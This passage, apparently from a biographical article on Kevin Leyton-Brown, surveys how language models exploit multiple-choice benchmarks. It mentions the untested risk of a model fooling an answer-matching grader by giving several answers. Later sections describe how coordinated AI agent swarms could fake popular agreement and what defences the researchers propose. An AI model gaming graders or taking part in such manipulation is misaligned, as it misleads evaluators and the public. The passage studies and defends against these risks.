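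Their results are good evidence against the claim that success with the options alone proves a model or a benchmark faulty. They also make it less clear that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting options, although Balepur's team compared each model with and without reasoning, whereas the UBC team compared models trained to reason with models only asked to reason.

The main claim still stands, because a multiple-choice score can overstate how well a model will answer when nobody supplies the options. Working out a question from its possible answers takes skill, but that skill is no use to someone who has just asked the question. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber had argued in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* for tests in which models write and explain their own answers, so the reply was not a defence of the multiple-choice format.

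Someone who knows the law can sometimes answer a legal exam question without reading it. Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*. One question is what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the law. Anyone who knows the civil code could probably recognize the genuine rule from the options alone.

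Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of these right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, where guessing would score about 25%. Filtering a benchmark against one model therefore does little to stop a stronger one from answering without the question. Options that refer to statements in the question did work. LEXam, another legal benchmark, uses options such as "i and iii", and models scored no better than chance on them when the question was hidden.

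### Answer matching and other repairs

The UBC researchers recommended that benchmark designers separate reasoning from picking an option and report a result for each. They also recommended writing questions that make sense without the options, and either defining a standard free-text answer or matching the model's answer to an option afterwards. They advised against relying on harder wrong answers to prevent exploitation. In their ICML summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, they added that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake, so multiple choice is also a poor way to diagnose errors.

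Answer matching follows the second recommendation but uses another language model as the grader, which the UBC team had avoided for fear of bias. The tested model answers in free text, and the grader is given the correct answer and checks only whether the two mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with reliable grading using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers, a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple-choice results scored 0.26. The much larger DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 when grading without the correct answer and 0.98 with it.

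They also had models judge each option true or false separately, which they consider essentially what a none-of-the-above test requires. The average score was nearly right, about 50% against 52% for answer matching. But agreement on individual questions was only 0.43, so the method often gave credit on the wrong questions.

On the GPQA Diamond questions that people had checked for a single clear answer, accuracy fell by more than 20% when models answered in free text, and the best model scored 60%. That checking makes this better evidence of a real gap than the UBC team's figure. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer answers when they were given options.

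The method does not suit tasks with many acceptable answers, such as translation, and the checking tilted the questions towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader, for example by giving several answers at once. Graders given the correct answer can still disagree. In the video study, a Claude model accepted 63.2% of Gemini's free-text answers on one benchmark, and an OpenAI model accepted 54.0%.

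For someone choosing between models, the ranking may matter more than the scores. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when answer matching replaced multiple choice. But in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models ranked in the same order on 150 news questions in both multiple choice and free text, even though GPT-5 scored about 15% lower in free text. Multiple choice can therefore rank models correctly even when it inflates their scores, but it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

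Models can reach correct answers without solving the problem properly even when a test gives no options. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), researchers at Alibaba looked for correct final answers that models had reached by guessing, numerical search or trying out candidates, without a valid derivation. These made up 8.2% to 44.1% of credited answers, depending on the model. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions.

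### How developers test models in 2026

Leading developers now give more prominence to tests in which a model has to carry out a task. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it highlighted coding, computer and browser use, the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark unrelated to ARC. That month Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on a set of cybersecurity tests that included ExploitBench.

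Independent testers still used multiple-choice benchmarks when they assessed Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) included GPQA in its main index, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* covered both GPQA and MMLU-Pro. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, lists the model's GPQA Diamond score as 94.1% and marks the benchmark as "saturated". That score does not measure how well the model would answer the questions without the options.

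Scores on the newer tests also depend on how people run them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. But Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, reported that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software, which treats every developer's model the same way, and came close to a perfect score only with a custom adapter.

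## His public views on work, wealth and democracy, 2024 to 2026

Leyton-Brown has discussed AI's effects on jobs, wealth and elections mostly in interviews and in two co-written papers, one about Canadian businesses and one about democracy. He gave his fullest account of the economic effects in the Spring 2024 issue of UBC's alumni magazine.

### "Basically free labour"

He told the magazine that AI can bring great benefits even when nobody is trying to do good with it, because "it's basically free labour". He expected living standards to rise as people found more uses for AI. He thought it would then be up to society to decide how to share the gains.

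Suppose a firm pays a translator $200 for a job that AI can do equally well for $2. The firm saves $198 and the translator loses $200, so at first most of the money has only changed hands. Society gets richer when the translator does something else useful with the time. If that other work pays $150, total output rises by $148, but the translator is still $50 worse off. Free labour can therefore raise average living standards while making some people poorer, and the average gain depends on displaced workers finding something else worth doing.

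The gains may also be slow. In *From Hype to Output*, a commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Wyonch (2026) noted that technologies with many uses have often taken decades to produce measurable gains across an economy. About 12% of Canadian businesses use AI, and most of them report little change in employment since adopting it. So far, Canadian data offer little support for either a boom or mass job displacement.

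In the interview, Leyton-Brown didn't propose a specific way to share the gains, though the 2016 AI100 report, which he co-signed, had mentioned a basic income and better public services. Calling distribution a political choice is reasonable, but it assumes that people who lose income will keep enough political influence to get some of it back.

### Tellers, radiologists and programmers

He thought displacing workers could itself be a "win". His example was the cash machine, which led banks to open more branches and focus on customer service and selling financial products.

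More branches do not necessarily mean more tellers. If machines halve the number of tellers each branch needs, a bank has to double its branches to employ as many as before. The example is also weaker over a longer period, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and 364,000 in 2022. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, whereas online banking removed much of the reason to visit a branch. AI will probably resemble cash machines in some occupations and online banking in others.

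Radiologists, his other example, have done better. He expected them to move to more valuable tasks that AI could not do. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. This fits his view, although it shows only that AI had not reduced demand by then. (The research the interview mentions in this connection used AI on electrocardiograms, which cardiologists usually read.)

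He was most confident about his own field, computer science. He said AI might write elementary code, but the field takes creativity and teamwork and so "isn't the sort of thing that can easily be replaced by AI". His comment about elementary code is out of date. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

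A port suits AI because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Someone still had to decide that the port was worth doing and supervise it. But the half a million lines of code had only one supervisor, and a field can still have creative work while employing far fewer people to do it.

Leyton-Brown also suggested jobs in which people want a human, such as teaching, coaching, massage and family medicine. This advice may last longer than his prediction about programmers, since it depends on what customers prefer rather than on what AI cannot do.

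### Costly to make, cheap to deploy

Leyton-Brown called AI "a kind of democratizing force" and was not worried that big AI companies would hoard the benefits. He said AI is "expensive to make, but cheap to deploy", so a small number of people would find it hard to control.

Economists usually draw nearly the opposite conclusion from that combination of costs. The UBC alumni magazine cites an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, which is $78 per user with a million users but only 78 cents with 100 million. The producer with the most users can therefore charge the least, which tends to leave a market with a few large firms.

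Downloadable models are the best evidence for his view. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have published models that anyone with suitable hardware can run without the developer's permission. But somebody has to pay to train each new model, and the leading firms also have stronger models that they haven't released, which cheap deployment doesn't make available to others.

AI can also be widely used while its ownership is concentrated. Axios reported in September 2026, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that Anthropic's coming stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion. Customers may benefit greatly from its products, but most of that value would belong to a fairly small group of shareholders. Leyton-Brown's argument is much stronger for access to AI than for the wealth AI creates.

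He did see one problem with the cost of AI, which is that research goes "where there is money". He thought academics should use their freedom to work on other problems, and saw a moral obligation to help underserved communities, particularly in the developing world. Besides Kudu, his crop market in Uganda, he has worked on directing donations to the food banks that need them most. Students in his course on AI for social impact identified parts of downtown Vancouver where drivers would save time by using city car parks instead of looking for street parking, and presented the results to City Hall.

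That freedom has limits. In the 2025 paper on Canadian businesses, he and his co-authors wrote that Canadian academics rely heavily on industry partnerships to pay their graduate students.

He also warned against "the colonialist impulse to say this is going to make life better". The interviewer remarked that Leyton-Brown kept revealing himself to be an optimist. His prediction about living standards is in tension with the warning, but the two are compatible if the prediction is about averages and the warning is about deciding for a particular community what it needs.

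### Getting Canadian businesses to use AI

His most detailed policy proposals address the low use of AI by Canadian businesses. Leyton-Brown, Heeren and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI Is Not Rocket Science* that Canada ranked second in the world for top-tier AI researchers but 20th among OECD countries for business adoption. The adoption ranking used data from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

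The seven UBC computer scientists blamed a problem of matching. Rocket scientists know which industry needs them. AI applies to almost everything, so its researchers specialise in methods, and the head of a medical records company who reads their web pages cannot tell whom to call. They made four proposals:

- a "concierge service" whose staff understand both the research and what companies need;
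- a few hours of free advice for each company, with the adviser earning scholarships for students;
- grants for trios made up of an AI researcher, an academic who knows the field of application, and a company or other organisation;
- much more AI training, from basic literacy to full degrees.

The suggested rate for the second was one semester of student funding for every eight hours of meetings. An hour a week for 48 weeks would earn six semesters, enough to support two students all year. Professors could spend the money on students working on any topic, including research that no company wanted. This would give academics some of the freedom he had praised in 2024.

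The evidence for the proposals is thin. The best figure comes from a UBC programme that pays junior researchers to work between data scientists, other academics and industry. It has brought in almost four times its cost in outside research money. That shows the programme is good at raising funds, but not that the companies became more productive. The authors also work in a department that would benefit from the funding.

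Their diagnosis has some independent support. Wyonch found that many firms say they lack the knowledge to use AI effectively, but that many others say AI is not relevant to them. A concierge would help the second group less.

In June 2026 the federal government launched a national strategy, AI for All. Its target is to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race*. In *Canada Can't Subsidize Its Way to AI Adoption*, Wang (2026) objected that the strategy focuses on lowering costs when most firms struggle to find valuable uses for AI, a view close to the UBC group's.

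UBC offered Leyton-Brown to journalists as an expert who could comment on Canada's federal AI strategy the day it came out, in *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026). Two days later, Energi Media ran an interview with him headlined "Can Canada's New Strategy Turn AI Leadership Into Productivity Gains?", according to UBC Computer Science's list of press coverage.

### How an AI swarm could fake agreement

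He has been gloomier about democracy. He and 21 co-authors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa, warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) that groups of AI agents could manipulate public opinion. They posted a preprint in June 2025, and *Science* published the article in January 2026. Most of the names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

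An AI swarm is a set of AI-run accounts or agents that coordinate towards a shared aim. Older bot networks mostly repeated a script. By the paper's definition, the agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories, vary their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

Older influence operations had little measurable effect. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Such campaigns needed many paid workers and were easy to recognise because, as Leyton-Brown told Amii, the accounts posted at the same time and had "no friends but each other". Language models remove most of the labour cost and can give every account its own writing style.

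A swarm could use those voices to make an opinion look popular. Its accounts might like one another's posts, raise the same idea in unconnected communities, and stage conversations for others to read. Leyton-Brown pointed out that people who are wary of a stranger's direct reply may be less wary of a conversation they seem to be overhearing.

An example shows why this could work. Suppose a user thinks a stranger has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each independent endorsement then doubles the user's odds that the claim is true, so ten of them turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If one operator posted all ten and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, they are not evidence for it. But a user who cannot tell that they share a source will still be almost certain the claim is true.

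Leyton-Brown worries less about false beliefs than about people ceasing to trust strangers at all, and the same example helps to explain why. Suppose the user now suspects there is a 10% chance that all ten accounts belong to a swarm that would endorse the claim whether or not it was true. The odds become

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^10) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^10) ≈ 1.96

or about 2 to 1. Ten honest strangers now carry as much weight as one did before. A celebrity whose identity is not in doubt loses nothing. In UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), he predicted this result, with celebrities gaining influence and grassroots messages finding it harder to break through. The article itself allows for a better outcome in which people rely more on accountable journalism.

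### What researchers have measured

Several parts of the threat already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people, and others in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared around the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently to get the text into language models' training data.

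None of these is a swarm. Full-scale swarms "remain theoretical", according to UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), and the authors describe the harms to democracy as conditional. Amii wrote that AI-assisted campaigns in India and Taiwan appear to have been much more effective than earlier ones, but its article gives no measurements of their effect on opinions or votes. According to the accepted manuscript itself, field experiments on online manipulation "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts".

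A sceptic can accept that swarms are feasible but doubt that they would change many minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Conversations with the models changed political opinions, but tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which weakens the claim that swarms would gain much of their power from tailoring. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas people on social media can scroll past a swarm's posts.

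Some of the experiments' findings are less reassuring. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make models less accurate. Two of the researchers, David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, also co-wrote the swarms article.

Another of its authors, Andrea Baronchelli, in effect answered the sceptic in a statement from City St George's, University of London, where he described the danger as a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms". A swarm might convince people that everyone around them holds a certain view without ever winning an argument. The experiments used one-to-one conversations, which do not test this, so they neither confirm nor refute the article's central forecast.

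### Defences, and the cost of cheap AI

The authors want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they do not expect to stop every one. Platforms would continuously monitor accounts for unlikely patterns of coordination, submit to audits and test their detectors against simulated swarms. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides suspicious posts. An "AI Influence Observatory" would collect evidence and publish verified incidents. In the accepted manuscript, the authors wanted the United Nations to back it, while the later text describes a looser network of academics, charities and international bodies.

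Detectors will also flag real people, because real grassroots campaigns come in bursts too. If 1% of accounts belong to swarms, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 fake accounts and 99 real ones in every 10,000. Identity checks would reduce these errors, but they can endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous, so the authors suggest letting verified users post without revealing their names.

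They also want to make manipulation less profitable by withholding payment for content spread by swarms and by removing rule-breaking platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They admit that politicians who benefit from manipulation may block such measures, and that platforms earn money from fake accounts' activity.

In 2024 Leyton-Brown called cheap deployment democratizing, but it would also make swarms cheap. He said then that once a technology is out, "you can't limit its access or what it gets used for". In 2026 he and his co-authors listed open model releases among the things that make influence campaigns easier. Anyone running a downloaded model can try to remove its safeguards, so much of the defence is left to the platforms.

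He hopes society will choose how to share AI's gains. Swarms could make that harder, because voters can hardly choose well if they cannot tell what other voters think.

### What is known of his position on AI safety

Leyton-Brown's recorded views on AI safety mostly concern misuse. UBC offered him to journalists for comment on "AI risks to democracy" in February 2026, after reports that OpenAI had banned the perpetrator of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, from ChatGPT. On 5 March he appeared in a CityNews story headlined "Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review".

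UBC again named him as an expert on 11 September, in UBC News' *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026). A former Anthropic employee had just claimed that the people building AI believe it could threaten all human life by the end of the decade. Axios reported that week that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. UBC listed Leyton-Brown's topics as predicting human behaviour, AI adoption in Canada and the economy. No interviews with him following that notice have been found.

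No statement by Leyton-Brown was found on extinction risk, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or a pause in AI development. Neither that absence nor a press office's list of topics is evidence of his views on them. The 2016 AI100 panel, of which he was a member, saw no imminent threat to humankind, but that was a joint judgement about much weaker systems. According to Amii, he has called for more research on swarms and other areas of AI safety, and he noted that the platforms hold much of the data researchers would need.
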